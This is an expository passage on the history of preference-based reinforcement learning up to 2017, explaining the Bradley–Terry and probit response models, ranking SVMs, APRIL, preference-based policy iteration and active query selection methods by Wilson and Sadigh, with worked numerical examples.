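# Preference-based reinforcement learning before 2017, and what Christiano et al. added

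## How comparisons become scores: the Bradley–Terry model

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, from judgements of the form "this behaviour is better than that one". In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error at collecting a numerical reward, which a programmer normally writes. In the preference-based version, a person compares pieces of the agent's behaviour, and an algorithm turns these comparisons into a score for the agent to maximise. Researchers built the main early methods between 2011 and 2017, and the approach later became a standard part of training chatbots.

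A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. A clip is a short piece of a trajectory. A reward function gives each step a number, and training changes the policy to increase the total. A preference query is a request for a person to judge which of two trajectories or clips is better.

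Comparisons help when a task is hard to specify or demonstrate, because a designer can still watch two clips and recognise the better attempt. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and it is unclear how to define "well scrambled" in those terms. A rough substitute often leads to behaviour that earns a high reward but isn't what the designer wanted. The designer could instead demonstrate the task for an algorithm to copy, but that is hard when the robot has many joints and a body nothing like a human's.

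Each answer is only a choice between two options, but reinforcement learning needs numbers. A response model connects the two by assuming how likely a person is to choose each option, given the options' scores. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which comes from the statistics of taste testing.

### Strengths and scores

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. In *Paired Comparisons* (1982), Bradley traced his interest to sensory testing, where there is no natural scale and tasters tire quickly. People find it easier to judge two samples at a time than ten. One of the 1952 examples concerns roast pork from pigs fed three different diets.

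Suppose option A has strength p and option B has strength q, both positive numbers. The probability that a person chooses A is

p / (p + q).

An option of strength 3 therefore beats an option of strength 1 three times in four. Most later work uses the logarithms of the strengths. With a = log p and b = log q, the same probability is

1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))).

In this form only the difference between the scores matters, and it equals the log-odds of choosing A (the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's). Chess ratings rest on much the same idea. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo proposed the formula for chess tournaments in 1929, and Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it independently (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*). The psychologist Louis Thurstone had published a close relative in 1927. In 1959 Duncan Luce extended the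 rule to choices among more than two options. Under his rule, people choose each option with probability proportional to its strength, so the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. When there are only two options, Luce's rule is the Bradley–Terry model.

Christiano and colleagues applied the Bradley–Terry model to an agent by treating clips of its behavior as the options and scoring each clip as the sum of the rewards of its steps. When an algorithm infers the score of a whole trajectory from comparisons, that score is also called a utility.

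### Fitting the scores

The standard method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the scores that make the observed answers most probable. For each answer, the model gives a probability to the option the person actually chose, and the best scores maximise the product of these probabilities. In practice a program minimises the sum of their negative logarithms, which amounts to logistic regression on score differences. At the best fit, each option's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

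Bradley works through a taste test of four variations of one product, with 372 comparisons. The algorithm starts with equal strengths. For each variation, it divides the number of wins by a sum over the variation's opponents. Each term in that sum is the number of comparisons between the two variations divided by the total of their current strengths. The algorithm rescales the results to total 1 and repeats. About ten rounds are enough, and here they give strengths of 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143.

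| Pair | Choices of the first | Observed share | Share from fitted strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 1 | 112 of 140 | 80% | 83% |
| 3 against 1 | 39 of 54 | 72% | 68% |
| 4 against 1 | 34 of 57 | 60% | 57% |
| 2 against 3 | 46 of 63 | 73% | 69% |
| 2 against 4 | 47 of 58 | 81% | 78% |
| 3 against 4 | no comparisons | – | 62% |

The four strengths sum to 1, so the model fits only three numbers, and these reproduce the five observed shares to within a few points. Bradley's test of fit gives no reason to doubt the model, since chance alone would produce a discrepancy at least this large about 36% of the time. The last row shows why the method is useful for training agents. Nobody compared variations 3 and 4, but the scores still give a probability for that pair.

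When data are scarce, one option may win every comparison it appears in. The likelihood then keeps rising as that option's score grows, so no finite score maximizes it. Methods that learn from few comparisons usually add a penalty on large scores or a prior over the scores.

Training an agent also differs from a taste test because it may involve thousands of clips, most of which no person will ever see. The methods therefore compute scores from features, which are measured properties of a trajectory such as speed or time spent in a region, and fit a weight for each feature. A neural network can replace the weighted sum. In *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) treat the reward models behind chatbots as this kind of extension, in which one shared function scores options that nobody has compared.

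### What the answers leave open

If the rewards in two clips add up to 2 and 1, the gap is 1 and the probability that a person chooses the first clip is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. Adding 10 to both totals changes neither the gap nor the probability. Doubling both totals, to 4 and 2, widens the gap to 2 and raises the probability to 0.88.

If all clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change any choice probability, so no number of comparisons can determine the reward's zero point. When every run lasts equally long, the constant doesn't affect which policy is best. But when the agent can end a run early, a positive constant gives it a reason to prolong the run, and a negative one gives it a reason to stop.

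The model gets the scale of its reward totals by assuming a fixed amount of randomness in people's answers. Doubling the totals changed the probability only because that randomness stayed the same. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) makes this assumption explicit with a "rationality constant" that multiplies the totals. When the constant is zero, the answers are coin flips, and as it grows they approach perfect consistency. Totals of 2 and 1 with a constant of 2 give the same probabilities as totals of 4 and 2 with a constant of 1. A large fitted gap between totals may therefore mean that people care a lot about the difference, or only that they find it easy to see.

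A single comparison also gives information only about the clips' total rewards. Inferring how the reward is divided among a clip's steps requires other comparisons, in which some of the same situations appear alongside different ones, or the restrictions that the features impose on the reward.

### The probit model and the ranking margin

Thurstone's version assumes that each option produces a sensation whose strength varies from one occasion to the next around a typical value, and that the person reports whichever sensation is stronger. If the variation follows a normal distribution with equal spread for every option, the probability of choosing A is the cumulative normal curve evaluated at a suitably scaled a − b. This is the probit response model, which Aaron Wilson and colleagues used in a 2012 query method. Replacing the normal distribution with a Gumbel distribution gives the Bradley–Terry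 model.

The Bradley–Terry and probit models are hard to tell apart on ordinary data. Bradley cites a comparison using preferences between typewriter carbon papers, in which they gave very similar results. They diverge when one option is strongly preferred. Suppose A beats B 95% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, C beats A about once in 360 trials; under probit, about once in 2,000. One careless click on an easy pair is therefore much stronger evidence against a probit fit. It can distort a Bradley–Terry fit too, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that an answer is random.

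The ranking support vector machine uses a margin instead of probabilities. For every answer "A is better than B", it requires A's score to exceed B's by at least a fixed amount, conventionally 1. When these constraints conflict, the algorithm allows shortfalls but penalizes each in proportion to its size, and it balances reducing the total penalty against keeping the feature weights small. Once a pair meets the margin, widening the gap does not reduce the penalty further.

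Bradley–Terry and the margin method give different scores when people disagree about a comparison. If seven people in ten prefer A, Bradley–Terry sets the gap between the two scores at log(7/3), or 0.85. If nine in ten do, the gap is 2.2. Leaving aside the pressure towards small weights, the margin method sets the gap at 1 in both cases. Its scores show which option the majority prefers but not the size of the majority, so they can't be converted into choice probabilities.

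### A case the model cannot fit

Suppose people choose A over B 70% of the time, and B over C 70% of the time, so the odds are 7 to 3 in both comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model, log-odds add along a chain, which means the odds multiply. The model therefore predicts that people will choose A over C with odds of 49 to 9, or 84% of the time. A probit model predicts 85%. Hamilton and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model can be derived from this multiplication rule, so rejecting the rule means rejecting the model.

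Now suppose that people who compare A and C directly choose C 60% of the time. No scores can fit all three results, because the first two imply a > b and b > c, so a > c, and A would have to be chosen over C more than half the time. A fitting program will still return scores. With 100 answers for each pair, maximum likelihood puts A over B at 53%, B over C at 53% and A over C at 57%. The fit makes two clear preferences look nearly even and reverses the third, and these errors can't be detected from the scores alone.

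The model can fail even without a cycle. If A beat C 60% of the time, people's majority choices would be consistent, but A's advantage over C would be smaller than its advantage over B. As Fang and colleagues explain, this rules out every model in which the probability rises with the score difference, including probit. The restriction is severe, because ten options form 45 pairs, each of which could have its own probability, and the model has only nine free numbers to describe them.

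Cycles can arise in one person's preferences when different attributes decide different comparisons, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes. They can also arise in a group whose members each have consistent preferences. Suppose one person ranks the options A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses this paradox, Condorcet's, to argue that no reward model can represent some group preferences.

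Bradley and Terry's own pork data contain a milder version of the problem. One judge chose the first diet in one comparison out of ten, and the other chose it in seven. Pooling the two judges' results gives the three diets 8, 12 and 10 wins, which looks like near-indifference but doesn't describe either judge's preferences.

### How good an approximation is it?

Few people who use the model think it is literally true. They usually defend it as a useful approximation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it "a local approximation to a complex feedback process" that also involves fatigue, instructions and disagreement about values. Sun and Shen (2024) give a more precise defence in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. They argue that a reward model only has to rank options correctly, so distorted gaps between scores do no harm as long as the order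 is right.

That holds if the task is to pick the best of several finished answers, but it is less convincing for an agent that acts under uncertainty. Suppose one policy earns a sure total of 1, and another earns 0 or 3 with equal chance. The second is better on average, at 1.5. If the 3 shrinks to 1.8, the order of outcomes is unchanged, but the second policy's average drops to 0.9 and the agent should switch to the first. The order is not always preserved either. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four possible answers in two groups, where people's preferences on average favour the first group but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward gives that group the lower mean score.

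The largest tests of how well the model fits real judgements use votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, fitted scores to half of the votes and measured the misfit on the other half, over many random splits. They set a threshold that the misfit would exceed 5% of the time if the model were correct. The misfit exceeded it in about 10% of the splits for small groups of chatbots, and in about 60% for a group of 21. Some of that misfit may come from the order in which the answers appeared, since the test treated "A shown first" and "B shown first" separately and the model ignores order.

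Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, traced much of the trouble to comparisons between related chatbots. In 1.8 million Arena votes, the multiplication rule held almost exactly for unrelated chatbots, but votes between two versions of the same chatbot were as lopsided as the model would predict for a score gap 37% larger. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, for example, beat the 8-billion-parameter version in 64.7% of decisive votes, while results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. The likely reason is that near-copies share most of their quirks, so the few remaining differences stand out. Correcting for this effect barely changed the ranking, which supports Sun and Shen as far as order goes.

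These scores rate whole chatbots, whereas a reward model scores a single answer or clip. But two clips from the same policy are also near-copies, and a learner that compares an agent's attempts with one another constantly collects preferences on such pairs. Bakshi and colleagues checked human preferences between text summaries, the kind of data used to train reward models. Pairs from the same source were 1.17 times as decisive as predicted, but the effect was absent when they analyzed the training portion alone, and they leave the question open.

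Noisy answers can hurt learning even when the response model is correct. Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms with simulated experts, programs that answer queries in a person's place based on a known goal. One expert drew its answers from the Bradley–Terry formula, which both algorithms assume. The agents still often learned poorly, because noise produces wrong labels even when it follows the assumed distribution.

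When people compare clips, it is also unclear what they are scoring. They may judge a clip by its sum of rewards or by its regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. A clip that ends one step before the goal may contain no reward and no mistakes, so someone who judges by regret will like it far more than its sum of rewards suggests. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports experiments in which teaching people one of these models moved their answers towards it. How well a response model fits therefore depends partly on the instructions people receive before answering.

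## Learning from rankings of whole demonstrations

In 2011, *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, built a robot-training method around the ranking margin. The method was meant for swarms, in which many small, unreliable robots work together. A designer may know what the swarm should achieve but not what each robot should do, and so can't write a reward for a single robot or demonstrate its part. Simulation is a poor substitute for real trials, because the computation it needs grows faster than the size of the swarm and small manufacturing differences make the robots behave differently.

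The method starts from two demonstrations and then repeats four steps:

1. The robot demonstrates a policy.
2. A person, called the expert, places the demonstration in a ranking of all the earlier ones.
3. An algorithm fits a score to the ranking.
4. The robot tries out new policies on its own, and the one that does best on the score (plus a bonus for novelty) becomes the next demonstration.

The expert has to recognise progress but doesn't need to know how to solve the task. Akrour and colleagues aimed for a few dozen to a couple of hundred rankings in total. With so little data, the choice of features matters a great deal.

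### Features from the robot's own log

Each policy in the robot experiments was a neural network that turned readings from eight infrared sensors into commands for two motors. A score computed from the network's weights would be hard to learn, because a small change to one weight can make the robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle and change everything that follows. A robot working without a simulator also cannot measure features such as the distance to the goal, so the score could not be based on those either.

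Akrour and colleagues used the robot's log of sensor readings and motor commands instead. At each time step, a clustering algorithm compares the current values with those it has stored. If they differ from every stored set by more than a chosen threshold, the algorithm stores them as a new sensorimotor state. A demonstration's features are the fraction of time the robot spent in each state. Nobody has to know what the states mean. Their number grows exponentially as the threshold gets smaller, though it stayed below 1,000 in the experiments. The features also leave out the order of events.

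The score is a weighted sum of the time shares, and a ranking support vector machine finds the weights. Suppose the robot has discovered three states, and the expert prefers a demonstration with time shares of (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) to one with (0.6, 0.4, 0). The preferred demonstration must score at least 1 higher than the other. Subtracting the other's time shares from the preferred one's gives (−0.4, −0.1, 0.5), and the smallest weights that meet this requirement are proportional to that difference. Dividing the difference by its squared length, 0.16 + 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.42, gives weights of about (−0.95, −0.24, 1.19). The preferred demonstration then scores 0.33 and the other scores −0.67.

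This solution assumes a heavy penalty for falling short of the margin. The 2011 experiments used a penalty of 1 per unit of shortfall. With that penalty, a single comparison gives weights of only (−0.4, −0.1, 0.5) and a gap of 0.42, because larger weights would add more to the total being minimized than the reduced shortfall would subtract. Any penalty above about 2.4 gives the full margin here.

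### Why the search needs a diversity bonus

Suppose there is a fourth state that the robot hasn't yet discovered. Its time share is zero in both demonstrations, so its weight cannot affect the gap between their scores. The fit favors small weights, so it sets this one to zero. That zero is not evidence about whether the state is good or bad. But with the weights above, spending all the time in the third state scores 1.19, and every tenth of the time moved to the new state lowers the score by 0.12. If the search followed only the score, the robot would have no incentive to look for the new state, even if it were the goal.

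Akrour and colleagues therefore add a bonus for visiting different states from those in earlier demonstrations. Let a be the number of states that only the new policy visits, b the number that only the old one visits, and c the number that both visit. Their diversity is

(a + b − c) / (√(a + c) · √(b + c)).

The diversity equals −1 when the two policies visit exactly the same states. For the two demonstrations in the example, which share two states and differ in one, it is −0.41. The bonus is the diversity relative to the most similar earlier demonstration, multiplied by a factor that rises when a new demonstration is an improvement and falls slightly when it isn't.

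The search is evolutionary. It adds random noise to the weights of the best network so far, runs seven variants, keeps the best and repeats. This saves the expert's time but requires many more robot runs. In the maze experiment described below, the robot went through ten rounds between demonstrations, making 70 runs that the expert never saw.

### The maze and the two robots

Although the method was meant for robots without simulators, Akrour and colleagues tested it in a simulator, with a simulated expert, and averaged the results over 41 runs. The first robot task was to cross a maze in at most 2,000 time steps. The robot's sensors reached only 6 cm, so all places far from a wall looked alike. The simulated expert preferred the policy that came closer to the goal or reached it sooner, and declared a tie when the difference was small.

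The robot reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average. A version with no learned score, which consulted the expert about every candidate, needed 140. The 39 demonstrations required more than 39 comparisons, because placing the last one among the other 38 can take up to six. Fitting the score to the network's weights instead of the time shares saved no demonstrations, which supports the choice of time shares as features.

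In the other task, two robots running the same policy had to explore an arena together. The simulated expert counted the floor tiles that either robot visited while they were close together. Here the learned score reduced the number of demonstrations about tenfold.

The evidence on diversity is mixed. On a four-by-four grid, searching only for new behaviour found the best policy in about 20 demonstrations, while the full method took 30. In the maze and the arena, the same search did worse than consulting the expert about every candidate. Novelty alone seems to be enough only when there are few behaviours to try.

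### APRIL and the expected utility of selection

The diversity bonus treats all new states alike, even unpromising ones. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) replaced it with an estimate of how useful each demonstration would be. It also simplified the expert's job, which was now only to compare each new demonstration with the best one so far.

After a few rankings, many different sets of weights still fit all of them. Each set gives one score to the new demonstration and another to the current best. The expected utility of selection is the average, over these sets, of the higher of the two scores, because the expert will choose the better demonstration. Paolo Viappiani and Craig Boutilier had studied this measure for recommendation systems.

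Suppose two sets of weights are equally likely, and the current best demonstration scores 0.5 under both. Candidate X scores 0.6 under both, so its expected utility of selection is 0.6. Candidate Y scores 1 under one set and 0 under the other. Its average score is only 0.5, but the expert will keep the current best if Y scores 0. Its expected utility of selection is therefore (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, and the robot should demonstrate Y.

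With hundreds of features, the exact average is too expensive to compute, so APRIL makes two approximations. A candidate u divides the possible weights into those that rank it above the current best, u*, and those that rank it below. APRIL represents each group by a single set of weights, which it finds by adding the corresponding answer to the ranking and refitting the support vector machine. Call these w⁺ and w⁻. The other approximation concerns how likely each group is. Let F be the total that the support vector machine minimises. A high F means that the imagined answer is hard to reconcile with the earlier ones, so APRIL uses 1/F in place of the group's probability:

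(w⁺ · u) / F(w⁺) + (w⁻ · u*) / F(w⁻).

This also removes the need for a separate bonus for visiting new states, because the refit in which the candidate wins can credit the candidate for those states by giving them positive weights. In a test on artificial data, the approximation stayed close to a direct estimate based on 10,000 sampled sets of weights, though the match weakened as the number of features rose from 10 to 100.

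Akrour and colleagues compared APRIL with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstration. They tested both on two simulated problems, again with a simulated expert, and averaged the results over 101 runs. One problem was mountain car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The simulated expert preferred the attempt that reached the top sooner or came closer to it. Inverse reinforcement learning found an optimal policy after seven iterations, and APRIL matched it after about 15 rankings.

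The other problem was a simplified model of cancer treatment, in which a higher dose of a drug shrinks the tumour but raises toxicity. The simulated expert preferred the treatment with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity after 12 months. Inverse reinforcement learning needed only two iterations, but it started from an expert's trajectory, which nobody can provide for a swarm. APRIL again caught up after about 15 rankings, which amount to about 15 bits of information because each was a yes-or-no answer.

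A remaining weakness was that the expert judged whole runs of up to 1,000 steps, but might like or dislike a run because of one short part. As future work, the APRIL paper proposed learning preferences over fragments, by treating each run as a set of fragments of which only a few explain the ranking. The group returned to the idea in 2014, imagining a robot that could ask whether the expert disliked its dancing or its running.

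### Training a real robot, and allowing for mistakes

APRIL assumes that at least one set of weights fits all the answers. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag reported in *On-board Robot Interactive Training* (2013) that this assumption failed when people trained a real robot. Their robot, a small wheeled e-puck with a camera, had to drive up to a stationary robot whose lights were on. After each run of 80 time steps, the expert triggered the e-puck's front sensors to mark the run as better than the previous best, or its back sensors to mark it as worse, and then put it back at the start.

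In all five runs, the robot had learned to reach its target after five answers from the expert. In one run, the expert mistakenly preferred a trajectory in which the robot spent much less time at the target. The weight on "nothing in sight" rose above all the others and the robot went astray, but it recovered one iteration later.

The researchers themselves were the experts. They made the task easy by defining 16 states by hand, based on the target's distance and direction in the camera image, and by giving the robot a model of how its actions moved it between those states. This setup kept little of the 2011 idea of learning from the raw log without prior knowledge.

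The robot could recover because the new method included a response model. If the true gap between two scores exceeds a threshold, the expert always answers correctly. Below the threshold, the probability of a correct answer falls in a straight line, reaching one half when the gap is zero. The method doesn't know the threshold, so it averages over all values between zero and a maximum M, separately for each answer. With one threshold for all answers, a single bad mistake could spoil an otherwise consistent set. For a gap of z between 0 and M, the averaged probability of a correct answer is

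1/2 + (z / 2M) · (1 + log(M / z)).

A gap of a quarter of M gives the expert an 80% chance of ranking the pair correctly, and a gap of half of M gives 92%. From M upwards the probability of a mistake is zero, whereas in the Bradley–Terry model it is always positive. In *Interactive Robot Education*, which appears to describe the same e-puck trial, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag also proved that expert errors lower the expected utility of selection by at most about M/20. The loss is largest for medium gaps, which are small enough for the expert to misjudge but large enough for the mistake to matter. The method can therefore ignore errors when it chooses the next demonstration, as long as it allows for them when it updates the weights.

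Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, applied the same approach to more problems and examined what happens when the learner misjudges the expert's reliability. In a 25-state grid world, they set M separately for the simulated expert and for the learner's model of that expert. A fairly reliable expert (M = 1/4) made more mistakes when the learner assumed M = 1 than when it assumed the correct value. A learner that assumes many errors changes its weights slowly. It keeps showing poor demonstrations, which are hard to tell apart, and the expert therefore makes more errors. For the same reason, training is most delicate during the early demonstrations.

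### Who gave the answers

| Task | Who compared the demonstrations | Runs | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze (2011) | Simulated expert | 41 | 39 |
| Mountain car (2012) | Simulated expert | 101 | about 15 |
| Cancer treatment (2012) | Simulated expert | 101 | about 15 |
| E-puck robot (2013) | The researchers | 5 | 5 |
| Grid world (2014) | Simulated expert | 21 | 30 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart (2014) | Simulated expert | 48 | 2 |
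| Riding a bicycle (2014) | Simulated expert | 21 | 15 |
| Nao humanoid robot (2014) | Not stated | 5 | 10 or 24 |

The e-puck trial is the only one in which it is clear that people gave the answers. The Nao robot learned simple movements such as raising a hand. It needed 10 demonstrations when the task had 13 states and 24 when it had 20 states, but Akrour and colleagues don't say who judged them.

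The low counts also depend on what the learner had before the first question. For the pole, the researchers estimated a model of the cart's motion from 33,000 recorded transitions and supplied nine features, one centred on the balanced position, so the two judgements mainly had to show which feature mattered. In a retrospective talk, *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, Akrour (2024) observed that most research on learning from preferences still relied on simulated users, and that little was known about how well they matched real ones.

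### Ranking actions instead of demonstrations

At the same 2011 conference, Weiwei Cheng, Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues presented preference-based policy iteration, which learns which action is better in a given state instead of fitting a score to whole demonstrations. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues gave the full account in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* in 2012. They point to annotated chess games, in which commentators mark moves as good, dubious or blunders without saying how much each is worth.

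In each rollout, the algorithm puts a simulator into a chosen state, tries one action, and then follows the current policy to the end. It makes several rollouts for each action, and if one action does significantly better than another, it records that preference for that state. It uses these preferences to train a classifier for every pair of actions, and the new policy takes the action that gets the most votes from the classifiers. The cycle then repeats with the new policy, because a preference between two actions depends on the policy that follows them.

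An older version of the algorithm learned from a state only if one action clearly beat all the others. With nine actions to choose from, it could use 27% of the sampled states when balancing a pendulum and 15% in mountain car. The version based on pairwise preferences could use 78% and 54%. It also succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with the number of actions.

Both of these problems had ordinary numerical rewards. Fürnkranz and colleagues tested preferences more closely on a version of the same cancer model. They considered the reward of −60 that earlier work had given a patient's death to be arbitrary. In their version, any treatment the patient survives is better than one the patient does not. If the patient survives both treatments, one is better only if it is at least as good on both peak toxicity and final tumour size. Otherwise the algorithm records no preference. APRIL's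 simulated expert, by contrast, used a numerical reward, the sum of tumour size and toxicity. Among 200 simulated patients, the policy Fürnkranz and colleagues' algorithm learned led to fewer deaths than random doses or any of four fixed doses.

No person took part in these experiments, and involving one would be hard. The cancer study compared each of the six possible pairs of four doses ten times, so a single state required 60 judgements, whereas APRIL needed about 15 for the whole task. Rollouts also require a simulator that can start from any chosen state, and the swarm researchers had set out to do without one.

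## Choosing which trajectories to compare

*A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) introduced a method based on comparing two short clips that begin in the same state. A simulator that can start from any state can produce such pairs. The demonstrations in Akrour and colleagues' 2011 method had to be long enough to show how the robot divided its time between states. Wilson and colleagues wanted clips that were easier for an expert to judge, and most of theirs lasted only 10 or 20 time steps.

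Any start state and any two policies can form a query, but many of these queries would teach the learner almost nothing. Wilson and colleagues therefore used active query selection, in which the learner picks the comparison it expects to learn the most from.

### Judging clips against a hidden target

The method assumes that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever clip is closer to what that policy would have done from the same starting state. At each time step, the algorithm adds the distance between the clip's state and the target policy's state to the distance between their actions, then sums the results over the clip. Because the target policy may act partly at random, the algorithm averages this total over many possible runs of the policy.

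The probit response model turns distances into choice probabilities. Suppose clip A is at distance 2 from the target and clip B is at distance 3, so the gap is 1. If the noise in the expert's judgement has a standard deviation of 1, the probability of choosing A is the value of the cumulative normal curve at 1, which is 0.84. If the standard deviation is 2, the probability falls to 0.69.

The learner in this model estimates the target policy directly, without a reward function. In the experiments, the policy has between 12 and 100 parameters. The learner starts with a prior that favours small parameters and multiplies it by the probability of each answer the expert gives. The resulting posterior distribution has no simple formula, so the learner represents it with a set of sampled policies.

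The learner draws its samples with Hybrid Monte Carlo, which moves through the space of policy parameters with momentum and uses the slope of the posterior to steer towards more probable policies. Calculating the slope takes many simulated runs, because the distances depend on what each candidate policy would do. After the last question, the learner adopts the most probable policy among its samples.

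### Disagreement and belief change

Wilson and colleagues proposed two selection rules. In query by disagreement, the learner draws a start state, draws two policies from the posterior, and estimates how far apart their clips would be on average. If the distance exceeds a threshold, it shows the expert one clip from each policy. Otherwise it tries another start state, and if it runs out of attempts, it uses the pair with the largest estimated distance. The threshold is the gap at which the expert would choose the closer clip 95% of the time, or 1.64 when the noise is 1. The rule tends to produce clips that a person can tell apart.

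Expected belief change is more selective. The learner generates a set of candidate queries, calculates how much each possible answer would change the posterior, and averages these changes, weighted by each answer's probability. Suppose there are two equally likely candidates for the target. Under the first, clip A is at distance 2 and clip B at distance 3; under the second, the distances are reversed. If the expert chooses A, the probability of the first candidate rises from 0.5 to 0.84 and that of the second falls to 0.16, a total change of 0.68. Choosing B changes the probabilities by the same amounts in the opposite directions, so the expected belief change is also 0.68. For two identical clips it would be zero, because both answers are equally likely whatever the target.

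Both rules try to identify the target policy, whereas APRIL's rule looked for a demonstration that would improve on the current best.

### When choosing queries helped

The tests used four standard simulated problems and a simulated expert with a hand-designed target policy. For comparison, a random strategy drew both policies from the prior, ignoring all earlier answers. Every strategy eventually learned the target policy, but the number of queries it needed varied widely.

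In mountain car, random selection needed more than 500 queries to match 50 chosen by expected belief change. Active selection also helped greatly in balancing a pole on a cart. In both problems, large regions of the policy space produce nearly identical behaviour, so the two trajectories in a random pair were often hard to tell apart, and later queries resembled earlier ones.

Active selection barely helped in the other two problems. In acrobot, where a two-link robot swings itself up into a handstand, the random strategy found the target after only 25 queries, which left little room for improvement. The bicycle problem was easy because Wilson and colleagues used only nearly balanced start states. They did this because the bicycle falls from most positions whatever the rider does. From the balanced states, a 300-step clip makes a poor policy obvious, and good policies are common enough to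 appear in random pairs.

Expected belief change did slightly better than query by disagreement everywhere except on the bicycle, but took about ten times as much computation.

The mountain car result probably overstates how much the selection rules contribute. Both rules draw their policies from the posterior, which already reflects earlier answers, while the random strategy draws from the prior. A fairer test would draw random pairs from the posterior too. The simulated expert also answered using the response model the learner assumed, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work with a person who judges clips differently.

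The method also needs a simulator that can place the agent in any state, and a distribution of start states that are possible and relevant to the task. In the bicycle task, choosing that distribution by hand removed the uninformative queries, so neither rule was needed to remove them.

### Designing queries from scratch

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) went further in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, using continuous optimisation to design the trajectories in each query. Their paper appeared in July 2017, a month after the parallel work by Christiano and colleagues, which does not cite it.

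The main application was driving. People can show a car how they drive, but they may want the car to drive differently. Sadigh's dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), describes queries that each show two possible paths for one car. The starting positions and the movements of a second car are the same in both. The algorithm designs the whole scene, including the second car's behaviour, so it can produce queries about situations that ordinary driving data rarely contain, such as a choice between two bad outcomes.

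Here the learner does infer a reward, which is a weighted sum of five features: distance from the edge of the road, position in the lane, speed, heading and distance from the other car. It models the answers with Bradley–Terry, which applies the logistic function to the difference between the two trajectories' rewards. Multiplying all the weights by a positive number doesn't change which trajectory has the higher reward, so the method only considers weight vectors of length 1 or less. It starts by treating all of these as equally likely. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of each vector by the probability that vector gave to the answer. It samples from the resulting distribution with a Metropolis algorithm, a random walk that visits likely weights more often.

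The method rates each query by how much volume the answer would remove, where volume is the total belief across all weight vectors before the learner rescales it to 1. Suppose there are only two possible weight vectors, W and V, each with a belief of 0.5. W rewards speed, and under it the person has a 90% chance of choosing trajectory A, which overtakes, over trajectory B. V rewards distance from other cars, and under it the chance of choosing A is 10%. If the person chooses A, the beliefs become 0.45 and 0.05, which total 0.5, so half the volume is removed. Choosing B would also remove half.

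The two answers do not always remove equal amounts. If both weight vectors gave A a 90% chance, choosing A would remove only 0.1 and choosing B would remove 0.9. The learner cannot control the answer, so it looks for the query with the largest value of

min( E[1 − P(A)], E[1 − P(B)] ),

where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities of the two answers under one weight vector, and E is the average over the sampled vectors. This rules out questions whose answers are easy to predict. The objective varies smoothly with the starting positions and the cars' controls, so an optimiser can adjust these directly.

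Sadigh also proved that choosing queries one at a time in this way removes at least 95% as much volume as the best possible strategy if it uses three times as many queries, ignoring sampling and optimiser errors.

In simulations where a user with known weights answered the queries, the method recovered those weights faster than two alternatives. One picked a random scene and showed the best trajectories for two weight vectors drawn from the current belief. This is a tougher comparison than Wilson and colleagues' random strategy because it uses earlier answers. The other alternative searched a fixed sample of queries instead of designing new ones. It did no worse than the method when queries could be arbitrary feature differences that didn't have to come from real trajectories. Designing queries seems to help mainly because real trajectories have to obey the car's dynamics, which makes good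 queries hard to find by sampling.

Sadigh then ran a study in which each person answered 10 queries and rated trajectories produced with the learned weights and with altered weights. People tended to prefer the trajectories from the learned weights, but those weights were very similar for most participants. Sadigh suspected that the limited features and the simulator were responsible. The learning also started from the same reference distribution for every participant, and 10 answers may not have been enough to move the weights far from it. The study therefore doesn't show that the method can learn how one driver's preferences differ from another's.

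Designing queries was also slow. Stanford ILIAD's *Batch-Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), a blog post about follow-up work, lists an average of 79 seconds per query for driving and up to 189 seconds for other tasks. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) chose queries ten at a time from a large random sample instead of designing each one from scratch. This cut the time to between 4 and 6 seconds per query, but the learner needs more queries because it chooses all ten before seeing any answers.

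### Why identical trajectories remove the most volume

*Asking Easy Questions* (2019), by Bıyık, Palan, Sadigh and colleagues, identified a more basic problem. It proved that a query with two identical trajectories achieves the maximum possible volume removal, although the answer teaches the learner nothing.

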